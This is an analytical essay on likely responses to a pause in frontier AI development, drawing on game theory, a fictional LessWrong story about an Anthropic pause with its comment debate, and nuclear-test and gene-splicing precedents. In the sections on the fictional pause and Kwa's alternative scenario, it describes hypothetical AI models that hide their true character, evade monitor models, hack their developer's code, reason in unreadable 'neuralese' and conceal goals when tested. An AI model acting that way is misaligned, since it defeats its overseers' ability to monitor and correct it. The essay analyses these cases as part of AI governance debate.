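# How governments, AI companies, investors and the public would respond to a pause in frontier AI development

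## What a pause would be and who would respond

A pause in frontier AI development is a deliberate stop in the training of more capable AI systems, for a set time or until some condition is met. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems that exist or are in training. Only a few companies build them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in the United States, and Chinese developers are some months behind. Supporters of a pause mostly want time for research on controlling AI, and for the institutions that might govern it, to catch up with its capabilities. Opponents doubt that every developer would stop, and expect any that did to lose ground to the rest.

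An open letter calling for a six-month pause brought the idea to a wide public in 2023. In 2026, proposals came from within the industry. Anthropic called in June for a mechanism that would let developers and governments together slow or temporarily halt frontier work, Quartz (2026) reported, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed "pacing" the frontier. Individual companies have held back models and postponed training runs, but there has been no industry-wide pause. Predictions of how governments, rivals, investors and the public would respond to one therefore have to rely on smaller events, fiction and role-play. Researchers and activists who debated a pause in 2023 also could not agree on what the word meant, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*.

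### What stops, who decides and when it ends

A training run is the computation that produces a new model. A company that stops its training runs can still sell its existing models, and its researchers can still look for better methods. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that a cap on the computing power used in training does not by itself stop progress, because better data and algorithms continue to improve the models trained below the cap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a global halt, therefore restricts some research as well as hardware in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

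A company that only stops releasing a model can still use it in-house while customers wait. The US government caused something similar in mid-2026. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). Those restrictions limited access to the models but did not cover the training of their successors.

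A company can also stop recursive self-improvement, the use of its newest AI to build the next one. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research, and Amodei would like a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes both passages. A company can continue training during such a wait, with help from older models.

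These stops reduce different dangers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause, separates the danger of training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, from the danger of having a model of a given strength in use. A pause in training removes the first danger, but the danger from models already in use continues and falls only as safety research accumulates. A stop on release mainly limits the danger from use, while the danger from training stronger models continues.

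Pauses also differ in who decides on them. A single company's management can decide to stop and can define the pause itself. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, counts this as an advantage because the company can define the pause in terms of its existing teams and adjust the definition later to suit others. Companies acting together need a shared definition and may also need legal protection. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. A government can bind companies on its own territory but has much weaker means of influencing anyone beyond it, and a treaty binds only the countries that sign it.

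*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) distinguishes a halt from an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of halting on demand. A government could build an off switch without ever using it. Much of what the companies asked for in 2026 was an off switch. OpenAI, for instance, wanted an international organisation able to slow frontier development "when needed" (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*).

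The end of a pause is harder to design than the beginning. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but Finke notes that developers who expect no renewal will spend the pause preparing to restart. Chips also improve in the meantime, so AI progress may jump when development resumes, a problem known as compute overhang. Ending the pause when AI has become safe enough avoids an arbitrary date but invites disputes over what counts as safe enough and who certifies it. Past treaties offer little help, because none of the agreements Finke examined on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment had criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member may leave. Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for resuming, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

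A company acting alone can also stop for somewhat less than the length of its lead, ideally just before systems become dangerous. Participants in the 2023 debate called this a "surgical" pause. It could instead stop, then resume if nobody follows, the version Irving defends.

Pacing, which means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve, is none of these. Amodei says explicitly that it does not mean halting model training, and his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A government or rival that welcomes pacing has therefore not agreed to a pause, and may have welcomed pacing because it is not one. The events of 2026 nearest to a unilateral pause were short and partial. For example, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic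 delayed pretraining, the long first stage of a training run, by at least six weeks for its next model.

### Who would respond

The leading companies can stop their own training immediately. A company that paused alone would risk losing customers, staff and its position at the front. A common pause might benefit the leading companies, because it would tend to preserve their lead, and this is why Amodei's proposal met with suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive offered a plan for regulating the industry. The worry is regulatory capture, in which a firm shapes rules to serve its own interest. This worry does not show that the proposal is wrong, but it gives rivals a reason to see such proposals as manoeuvres.

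Companies behind the leader have the opposite interests. They gain if the leader pauses alone, but they may lose if everyone pauses, because they would be stuck behind it. They have the least reason to cooperate, although their cooperation matters most to the leader.

Chip suppliers and cloud firms control the hardware used to train frontier models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (2025) proposes using that control to set technical limits on large training runs, trace hardware and give regulators authority over both. Chip suppliers and cloud firms would lose orders in a pause, but how many depends on which activities stop. The chips that train new models also run existing ones for customers, so a training pause might shift some demand to that use as well as cut it.

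The US government has the most direct power over the leading developers, as the export controls showed. American policymakers worry that a slowdown at home would let China take the lead, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A pause by American companies alone would give China a chance to catch up, whereas a joint pause would keep its developers behind, by about seven months on Finke's estimate. China would still have a reason to join, because it would share in any catastrophe. In its draft treaty of November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute judged that neither government was yet worried enough to agree to a halt.

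Other governments can join an agreement, press for one, or stay outside and host frontier development. The last option limits how long any pause could hold, because a country with money and access to chips could quickly become a contender in frontier AI. Finke cites a frontier data centre built in around four months, and so recommends requiring four months' notice for withdrawal. Countries that stay in the agreement would forgo some of the economic gains of stronger AI, and few would have much say over the terms.

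Investors can sell, withhold money or press managers to resume. Roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios, and about a third of American wealth is in the same shares, so a fall in prices would hurt many people who don't think of themselves as AI investors. Employees can sign letters, refuse work or quit, at the cost of pay and equity. In July, more than 1,200 employees at leading companies signed a petition asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. The public can vote, protest and change what it buys. Under most versions of a pause, people would keep the AI products they already have but wait longer for better ones.

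### Why stopping alone loses

The signers of that petition said that no single company could slow down, because of "intense competitive pressure". Economists call this kind of problem a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose to pause or to race. The numbers in this example are invented, and a higher number means a better outcome for that company.

| | B pauses | B races |
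|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 2 by racing. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same holds for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

With these numbers, a credible promise by B to stop gives A a reason to stop only if the promise is conditional: B stops for as long as A does, and can tell whether A has. If B promised to stop no matter what, racing would become more attractive to A, which could then get 4. If the numbers are monthly payoffs over a year, A gets 12 × 3 = 36 by keeping the bargain. If A cheats and B notices after three months, A gets 3 × 4 and then, with both racing, 9 × 2, for a total of only 30. If B takes six months to notice, the two totals are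 equal, and if B takes any longer, A gains by cheating. The value of the promise therefore depends on how quickly B can detect cheating, which is why so much writing about pauses concerns inspectors and chip counts.

A law can change the payoffs directly by penalizing racing. If the penalty is greater than 1, A does better by pausing when B pauses. The penalty must be greater than 2 for A to do better by pausing whatever B does.

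Beliefs about danger also change the result. Suppose A comes to think that winning alone would be dangerous, and values it at 2.5 instead of 4. A now prefers to pause if B pauses, but still prefers to race if B races. A believable assurance is now enough, but without one, mutual racing remains stable. In a more detailed game between two countries, Gan also finds that a race would be stable even under conditions where an agreement would hold.

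Häggström rejects the whole calculation. He argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance of delay, unconditionally. In terms of the table, if every outcome with a racer in it ends in disaster, the pauser's lost market share hardly matters, so someone with those beliefs would pause alone. Irving's objection is more practical. Conditional promises look easier to extract than an outright stop, but they require managers to act on ambiguous evidence about what rivals will do, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

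### The arithmetic of a lead

How much pausing alone would hurt a leader's position depends on its lead, meaning the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. If a leader six months ahead stops training for four months and the follower keeps its speed, the leader restarts two months ahead.

A paused leader keeps more of its lead if the follower had been learning from it, for example through published methods or by training on its models' answers. The leader produces nothing new to learn from during the pause, and the follower has less left to copy as the gap closes. In Gan's baseline, 81% of the follower's early progress comes from the leader. For a rough calculation, suppose the leader pauses with a six-month lead and the follower gains one month of ground in the first month, 0.81 of it copied from the leader and 0.19 from its own research. If its own research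 continues at that rate while the copied part falls in proportion to the gap, the gap shrinks to 5, 4.1, 3.4 and then 2.7 months over the first four months. The follower catches up in the twelfth month, instead of the sixth if it had kept gaining a month of ground every month.

Gan derived the 81% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, by solving for the share that fits the example's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up. Because the figure is calculated rather than measured, the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. Other assumptions can be less favorable to the leader. In the same model, a follower that is six months behind but has equal computing power catches up in 4.4 months, so a four-month pause would use up nearly all of the lead.

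The catch-up time also shrinks during a pause, because computing power keeps growing. In Gan's example, it falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. This leaves a country less time to respond if it discovers secret training, so deterrence requires more monitoring, and voluntary cooperation is no longer worthwhile after month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep cooperation worthwhile until month 31.8, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the first day.

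These calculations leave out a lot, including the staff and customers who would leave during a pause and the larger stock of chips with which the leader would restart. They also treat "the lead" as one number. American developers may be seven months ahead of Chinese ones, while CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month of lead that it could give up. A four-month pause by Anthropic alone could therefore leave the United States ahead of China but Anthropic behind OpenAI.

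### How to judge a predicted response

Responses differ first in how firmly they commit anyone. The weakest is a statement, such as OpenAI's call for an international organisation. A meeting is stronger, and a voluntary commitment is stronger still, although the company can drop it, as Anthropic can with its 14-day wait. The strongest is a binding rule, which is a law, regulation or treaty that someone can enforce. This ranking does not measure effect. The export controls of mid-2026 were binding but did not restrict training.

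A prediction also needs a plausible timetable, which depends on who must agree, what evidence they would need and how long comparable steps have taken. Companies can respond with statements within days. Anthropic made its call on Thursday 4 June, and OpenAI made its own the following Monday. In September, Amodei committed to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access, and this led to an agreement with the nonprofit METR in October. Officials with existing powers can act within weeks. New laws usually take longer, and treaties between rivals take longer than laws. The United States and the Soviet Union opened talks on limiting strategic arms in November 1969 and signed the first limits in May 1972.

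Beijing seems unlikely to sign a matching pause within a month of one American company stopping. Anthropic, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, says a meaningful pause requires agreement among several well-resourced labs in several countries. The American and Chinese governments would also have to consent, and each would want proof that the other side had stopped. Under the AI Futures Project's plan for a verified pause, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres before anyone relied on it. China might well issue a statement within the month, and a meeting is possible, but a signed and verified treaty would have to be completed about thirty times faster than the first strategic arms limits were. A severe enough scare might speed up the talks, but governments would still have to hire inspectors, admit them and trust their findings.

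## A fictional pause by Anthropic and the objections to it

On 1 April 2026 Ruby, a member of the team that runs the discussion forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History [Fiction]*, a detailed short story about a unilateral pause, written as a news report. Anthropic had announced no such pause. Ruby invented the quotations about it, including those attributed to real people such as Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Senator Bernie Sanders, and credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 with drafting some of them. The story takes its background from the news of that spring, such as Anthropic's valuation of $380 billion and a bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt the building of AI data centres.

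In the story, Anthropic announces on Monday 30 March that it is stopping its training runs. It keeps its chatbot and coding tools on sale, attaches no conditions and gives no date for resuming. Officially, it says only that its safety techniques are "not yet adequate" for models this capable. Two anonymous insiders give different reasons. One says that the newest model followed its written principles on the surface but had a different character underneath, which further training failed to change. The other says that the new model could get past the weaker AI models Anthropic uses to monitor stronger ones. The fictional reporters cannot confirm either account.

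All the responses come between Monday's announcement and Wednesday, about 48 hours later.

| Who responds | What they do in the story |
|---|---|
| Stock market | By Tuesday's close Nvidia falls 8.3%, Amazon 4.7%, Microsoft 4.2% and Alphabet 3.9%. AI-related companies lose more than $800 billion in all. |
| Anthropic's investors | Private trading in its shares freezes, and the planned sale of shares to the public is on hold. |
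| US Congress | Three senators and five representatives become cosponsors of the data-centre bill, which had none. |
| UK, France, Germany, Canada and South Korea | They issue a joint statement calling for emergency negotiations on a binding international framework. |
| China | The foreign ministry expresses "deep concern" and calls for cooperation under the United Nations. |
| Rival companies | Altman praises the decision and offers jobs to Anthropic's staff. Google DeepMind talks to Anthropic's researchers about the risks. Elon Musk makes a joke. All of them carry on training. |
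| Public | A documentary and a book about the dangers of AI find new audiences. |

These responses commit governments to very little. The five nations ask for talks, China makes a statement, and the American bill gains eight supporters but does not pass. Even if it passed, companies could keep training models in their existing data centres, because the bill would only stop the construction of new ones. Investors are the only outsiders who lose heavily within the two days.

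### The claim that the story answers

Ruby was answering the argument that a company would be foolish to pause alone because less careful companies would move ahead. Anthropic had made a version of this argument five weeks earlier, when it dropped what many people had read as a promise to pause by itself if necessary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one developer stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive said more bluntly in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

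Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, gave the fullest version of the objection in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, a unilateral pause would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist". He also expected it to spur on other developers, and probably help them raise money and recruit. He thought some of the companies close behind the frontier would see it as an opportunity, not a warning. He could imagine future circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be the best way to raise the alarm, but he did not trust anyone to define them in advance.

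In the comments under the story, Ruby called it "crazy" to speak as though a unilateral pause would definitely do nothing. Ruby considered it a separate, debatable question whether a pause would be better than winning the race. The story only had to feel "at all believable" once the reader had accepted the pause itself.

Karnofsky expects a pause by Anthropic to have large effects and thinks most of them would be bad, so showing that a pause would have effects does not answer him. Some of his predictions come true in the story, where Altman invites Anthropic's staff to apply and several of them are already interviewing at OpenAI and other companies. To answer Karnofsky, Ruby would have to show that the political effects outweigh the help to rivals, but the story ends after two days, which is too soon to tell.

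### A pause without evidence

The first long comment under the story objects that Anthropic explains almost nothing. The commenter argues that the real company would stop only if something specific had frightened it, and that it would expect specialists elsewhere to be frightened too. A pause by one company makes the world safer mainly by convincing the others, so the company would have to show them what it had found. The fictional reporter writes that "the glaring question is why", which the commenter takes as proof that the announcement has failed.

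The comment refers to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it but giving no details. Staff and investors revolted, and he was back within days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not make the decision last without giving people a reason to accept it.

Ruby does offer a substitute for evidence, namely the price. An invented financial analyst remarks that nobody throws away $200 billion as a publicity stunt, and the invented Sanders makes a similar point. A costly act is indeed good evidence of sincerity, although another character in the story still suspects an attempt at regulatory capture. But a sincere company can be wrong. Suppose that a senator puts the chance of serious danger at 10%, and thinks that Anthropic would pause in half of the cases where the danger is real. If she also thinks it would pause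 by mistake in 40% of the cases where there is no danger, the announcement should raise her estimate only to 12%:

0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.12

If she puts the rate of mistaken pauses at 10%, her estimate rises to 36%, and at 1% it rises to 85%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how evidence that outsiders can check reduces the chance that the company has made a mistake, which the price cannot do. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher who wrote the longest reply to the story, said that if these events happened today, he would think Anthropic was being irrational and would be ambivalent about the pause. A finance minister is unlikely to be more impressed than a specialist like Kwa.

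Good evidence may be hard to publish, because describing a dangerous capability can help others build it. The company may also not have good evidence when it needs it. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer show that the risk from its models is low but cannot yet persuade others that it is high. Anthropic entered this zone in May 2025, when it introduced stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a randomized controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects the zone to be wide, and thinks most people would see a company that paused inside it as raising a false alarm. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an earlier essay, also said a global pause was unlikely "without much clearer evidence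 of serious risk".

Ruby conceded that the pause needed a better motive than the story provides, but doubted that Anthropic would explain itself fully. Many of Ruby's conversations with its employees had ended with "I can't talk about that." A company so used to secrecy might prefer to stop training without telling anyone, and might announce the pause only because it feared leaks or because senior staff forced it to. Such secrecy makes the unexplained pause in the first half of the story more plausible, but it makes the second half less plausible because governments would have even less reason to trust the company.

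### Governments, China and the rivals

One reader took the story for real news until reaching the joint statement by the five nations. The reader reasoned that they would have heard about the pause everywhere else before five governments could agree on a text. Kwa also cited the statement as an example of how "everything goes bizarrely well".

In the story, five governments read a vague statement by a private company in another country and agree within two days to seek a binding framework for an industry that operates mostly outside their territory. Governments can sometimes issue a joint statement that quickly. G7 leaders condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine on the day it began, but they had watched the troops gather for months, and nobody disputed what had happened. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which the governments' fictional statement invokes, was much milder and came out of a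 summit that Britain had announced about five months earlier. Separate expressions of concern and requests for a briefing would be more believable in the first two days. The story has some of these too, such as an offer by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, to check Anthropic's findings.

Kwa disagreed with the story about China's motives. His impression was that Beijing mostly does not believe in existential risk from AI and mainly wants relief from American export controls so that its companies can compete fairly. He expected developing countries, which are optimistic about AI, to be merely confused by the pause. Ruby found Kwa's view of China plausible but asked for evidence, and complained that people assume China will refuse while hardly anyone tries talking to it.

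The Chinese statement is plausible even if Kwa's objection is right. A government that wanted only to escape export controls would have good reason to praise cooperation under the United Nations, since the praise requires no concessions and makes Washington look like the obstacle. Ruby's fictional reporter partly acknowledges this, noting that China might say the same thing whether or not it meant to slow down. But the reporter then suggests that China would come to the negotiating table if the United States reconsidered. The statement is not evidence for that, because Beijing would issue it in either case.

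The story's prediction of how rivals would behave drew the least criticism. It also fits their incentives better than the other predictions do, since they lose nothing by offering praise and benefit if Anthropic pauses alone. Kwa doubted that OpenAI or Google DeepMind would even spend more on safety or adopt the precautions that Anthropic recommended. Ruby agreed that the story's world was not clearly on course for rules that could stop these companies, and put the chance of adequate legislation below 50% even if governments made a serious worldwide effort.

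Kwa also expected Anthropic's safety research to collapse, because the company could no longer pay for computing power. Ruby replied that research on existing models should need much less computing power than large training runs, and that the company would still have products to sell. It is uncertain how long customers would stay, but Ruby guessed that the products would fall behind within six to twelve months.

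### How likely is all of it together?

Ruby eventually stopped defending the speed of the reaction in the story, especially that of the joint statement, and "the conjunction of all those things happening". Ruby still found any one of the events, or some of them, plausible.

Take five: the market fall, the new cosponsors, the joint statement, the Chinese statement, and the rivals who praise the decision and carry on. Suppose that each has a 50% chance, and that none makes any other more or less likely. The chance of all five is then

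0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/32, or about 3%.

The chance that at least three of the five events happen is 16/32, or 50%, so Ruby's fallback position, that some subset of them is plausible, is much more likely to be right than the full story. The 48-hour deadline makes the full story even less likely. If the market and the rivals always respond within 48 hours when they respond at all, the cosponsors and China each do so half the time, and the five nations do so one time in ten, the chance of the full story happening on schedule is 1/32 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,280.

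In reality the responses would not be independent, because they share a cause. Everyone is reacting to the same announcement, and everyone will be more inclined to act if it is convincing. Suppose that there is an even chance that people find it convincing. If they do, each response has a 90% chance, and if they don't, each has a 10% chance. Each response taken alone still has a 50% chance, as before. But the chance of all five is now

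0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.295, or about 30%.

With a weaker link, where the chances are 70% and 30% instead of 90% and 10%, the figure is about 9%. It cannot exceed 50% however strong the link is, because the probability that all the events happen cannot be higher than the probability of the least likely one.

The common cause raises the figure so much only if it makes all five responses more likely, and it may not do that for the rivals' response. Convincing evidence of danger should make rival developers less willing to carry on as before. If their chance of carrying on is 10% when the announcement is convincing and 90% when it isn't, and the probabilities of the other four responses are unchanged, the chance of all five falls back to about 3%. Competition might keep the rivals training even when they are frightened, so the true chance is probably between 3% and the higher figure. Still,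 it would be odd for five governments to be alarmed enough to seek binding rules while every other developer was calm enough to continue.

The calculation also connects the objection about speed and coincidence to the one about evidence. Good evidence is the most obvious thing that could make governments, legislators and the public all act at once. In Ruby's story, Anthropic offers none, so the unconvincing case applies. The chance of all five responses in that case, using the 90% and 10% figures, is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

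Readers of a good story tend not to feel any of this. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people often judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of its parts, because the combination looks more like what they expect of the world. They ran one of their experiments, which *Conjunction Fallacy* retells, with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second group gave the higher figure, even though any case in which both events happen is also a case in which relations are suspended.

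The essay *Burdensome Details* advises forecasters to be wary of the word "and", and to cut their estimate substantially for each detail it adds. A kinder explanation of the analysts' answers is that the mention of Poland may have reminded them of a way relations could break down, and so made them take a breakdown more seriously. Stories can help readers in the same way. A reader who learns from Ruby's story how a pause might help a struggling bill should raise their estimate of the probability that the bill gains new cosponsors, but should still consider the whole story less likely than that one event.

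### What a story can test

Writing out a prediction shows where steps are missing. Ruby had to give Anthropic a reason for stopping, and commenters quickly pointed out that the reason was too weak to explain what followed. One commenter found the story useful because it made the pause seem implausible, and concluded that anyone who wants a pause needs a more specific plan than persuading companies that safety matters until they stop. The reader who believed the report up to the joint statement also showed Ruby that the earlier responses, including the market fall and the reaction in Congress, had passed as ordinary news.

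A story can also show that something is possible by describing a sequence in which each step could follow from the last, but it can't establish how likely or how large the effects would be. In this story Nvidia falls by 8.3%, a precise figure with no calculation behind it. The story's analysts expect Anthropic's shares to fall 50 to 70% and put the loss at $150 to $250 billion, but 50 to 70% of its $380 billion valuation is $190 to $266 billion. The discrepancy doesn't affect the plot, which is partly why it could go unnoticed.

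A more serious limit is that one author decides how everybody behaves. The invented Altman can do only what Ruby thought of, and the invented foreign ministry in Beijing has only the interests Ruby gave it. If Ruby is wrong about China, the story will be wrong too, however fluent and consistent it is. Real events can correct such errors, but those of 2026 were much smaller than the event in the story. Anthropic's pretraining delay, for example, shows only how people respond to a short postponement.

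### Kwa's alternative

Kwa did think that Anthropic could pause competently, and sketched how. His version begins inside the company, well before any announcement. Anthropic has a model he calls Agent-2.5 and is training its successor, Agent-3. It has been relying on three separate arguments that its models are safe: they are not capable of catastrophic harm, they have no inclination to cause it, and the company's monitoring would catch them if they tried. In Kwa's version, Anthropic needs proof that at least two of these arguments have failed together before it pauses, whereas in Ruby's it stops for reasons that outsiders can only guess at.

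In the sketch, all three fail. Agent-2.5 beats humans on every hacking test the company can find, and it keeps discovering ways to break into Anthropic's own code. It has coherent and dangerous goals. Monitoring fails too, partly because the model reasons in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people cannot read the way they read text.

Anthropic is two months ahead of its rivals at this point. Its safety policy requires it to delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It tries the cheapest repairs first. Engineers adjust the model's internal activity directly, then set three copies of an older model to monitor each copy of the new one, which quadruples the cost of running it. They train against the bad goals they have observed, but the improvement does not carry over to new situations. They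 redo a middle stage of training with safer methods. The results are inconclusive, because the model can tell when someone is testing it and may be hiding subtler goals. After three weeks, 40% of the company is working on the problem.

Kwa guesses that the delay costs Anthropic $2 billion of its valuation every day. That is about $60 billion a month, less than half the lowest estimate of what Ruby's Anthropic loses in two days. The pressure also differs in kind, because staff watch the lead shrink to one month and want to release one of the repaired versions, which might be safe. Kwa says that in a company with an optimistic culture, it would be very hard to conclude that another month of research won't be enough. In his story, Amodei overrules the staff and announces an indefinite pause while Anthropic is still ahead.

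Anthropic supports the announcement with evidence. It has learned through back channels that other companies see worrying behaviour in their own models. The AI Security Institute and METR help review Anthropic's findings. Anthropic then briefs its rivals at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and tells them that no known technique can fix the problem or even measure it. Public demonstrations show how close the model is to escaping human control. Amodei goes to Congress only after these steps, with an official from the institute and ideally Altman, to argue that the law should make every company pause. A week later he tells the United Nations why a draft policy would benefit even countries that are not fully convinced of the danger.

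In Ruby's story, governments respond to the pause itself, whereas Kwa has them respond to a specific proposal after outsiders have checked the evidence and rivals have heard it. Kwa is also more cautious about the outcome, saying only that sensible government action is "at least on the table" and that companies may cooperate.

This scenario still needs six things to happen. The safety arguments must fail, the repairs must fail, Amodei must choose to stop, rivals must find the same problem, reviewers must confirm it, and legislators must listen. If each step has an 80% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all six is 26%, and at 50% per step it is less than 2%. One commenter found even this version "a bit surprisingly positive", though more plausible than the original. This version's advantage over Ruby's story is that most steps make the next one easier. A rival that has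 seen the same behaviour in its own model is more likely to believe the briefing, and a senator is more likely to believe two companies than one.

Time is the tightest constraint. Anthropic spends the first month of its lead on repairs, so if rivals keep their pace, it has about one month left to undergo outside review, brief its competitors and persuade Congress. Karnofsky observes that the leader in a race is the most credible party to offer a draw, and in Kwa's version Anthropic is about to lose that position. Outside review alone could easily take the whole month if the reviewers first had to negotiate access. METR would not need to negotiate because it now has evaluators embedded at Anthropic.

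The back channels are also a weak point, since the plan depends on what they reveal and Kwa does not say how they would work. One commenter proposed a private button that chief executives could press to signal that they were not worried enough to pause alone but were willing to discuss a joint pause. The system would connect two executives only if both had pressed it. That would help companies that want to stop if others do but are afraid to say so first. But pressing the button would not commit anyone to a pause, so an executive could press it just to find out whether a rival was worried, then keep training.

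## How scientists and governments responded to earlier pauses

In Kwa's scenario, Anthropic has about a month to persuade outside reviewers, its rivals and Congress. Earlier attempts to stop dangerous work give some idea of how long such persuasion can take. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests in 1958. Biologists put off certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and influenza researchers stopped work on transmissible bird flu in 2012. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their largest models, but the companies continued.

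### Nuclear tests

India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" on nuclear tests on 2 April 1954, according to an American government *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* (1956). About a month earlier, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb had reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Nothing came of the proposal for four years. Then, on 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing as long as nobody else tested. It had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to start one, so the Soviet Union gave up little by stopping, and the announcement embarrassed the American government.

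Before agreeing to pause nuclear tests, President Eisenhower wanted to know whether cheating could be detected. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and concluded that 170 monitoring posts would detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for one year from the start of negotiations (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958). He would renew the suspension annually if inspections were working and wider arms talks were making progress. All three nuclear powers held more tests in the ten weeks before the talks opened on 31 October.

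The Americans and the British stopped testing nuclear weapons that day, but the Soviet Union continued for a few more days. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, said this freed the United States from its offer to stop, but kept to the offer "for the time being". The Soviet tests ended, and none of the three powers held a full-scale test for nearly three years. If Eisenhower had applied his condition strictly, the pause would have failed in its first week. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

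The formal American commitment to pause nuclear testing lapsed at the end of 1959. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) claimed the right to resume testing, promised to give notice first, and said that laboratory work on weapons would continue. For its last twenty months, the pause held largely because neither side wanted to be the one to end it. Soviet leaders probably expected the Americans to resume first and take the blame, according to a secret US intelligence estimate, *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961).

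In July 1961 Khrushchev told a meeting at the Kremlin that nuclear tests would resume, and only the physicist Andrei Sakharov openly objected, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. Soviet generals wanted tests for missile defence, among other things, and Khrushchev wanted concessions from the West over Berlin. His engineers had already spent many months preparing the test sites, without breaking any promise. This is a precedent for Finke's worry that AI developers would spend a pause preparing to restart. The Soviet Union announced its decision on 30 August, according to the Office of the Historian, and exploded the first bomb on 1 September. Four days later Kennedy ordered underground tests to resume (*Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, 1961). The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

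Disagreement over inspections had held up a permanent test ban from the start. The Americans wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, though Kennedy would eventually have accepted five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three, then none. He feared spies, and later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests, the only kind that needed on-site inspections, and finished a treaty in ten days (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it on 5 August, and it came into force on 10 October.

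The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. France and China did not join and tested above ground until 1974 and 1980 respectively. American military chiefs accepted the treaty in return for a large programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Fallout declined sharply, but weapons development continued, and the public pressed less hard for a complete ban once the most visible explosions had stopped.

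### Gene-splicing experiments

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. By 1973 they could put foreign genes into bacteria fairly easily, and some worried because the bacterium they used most, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the academy turned to Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The eleven signers admitted that they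 were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

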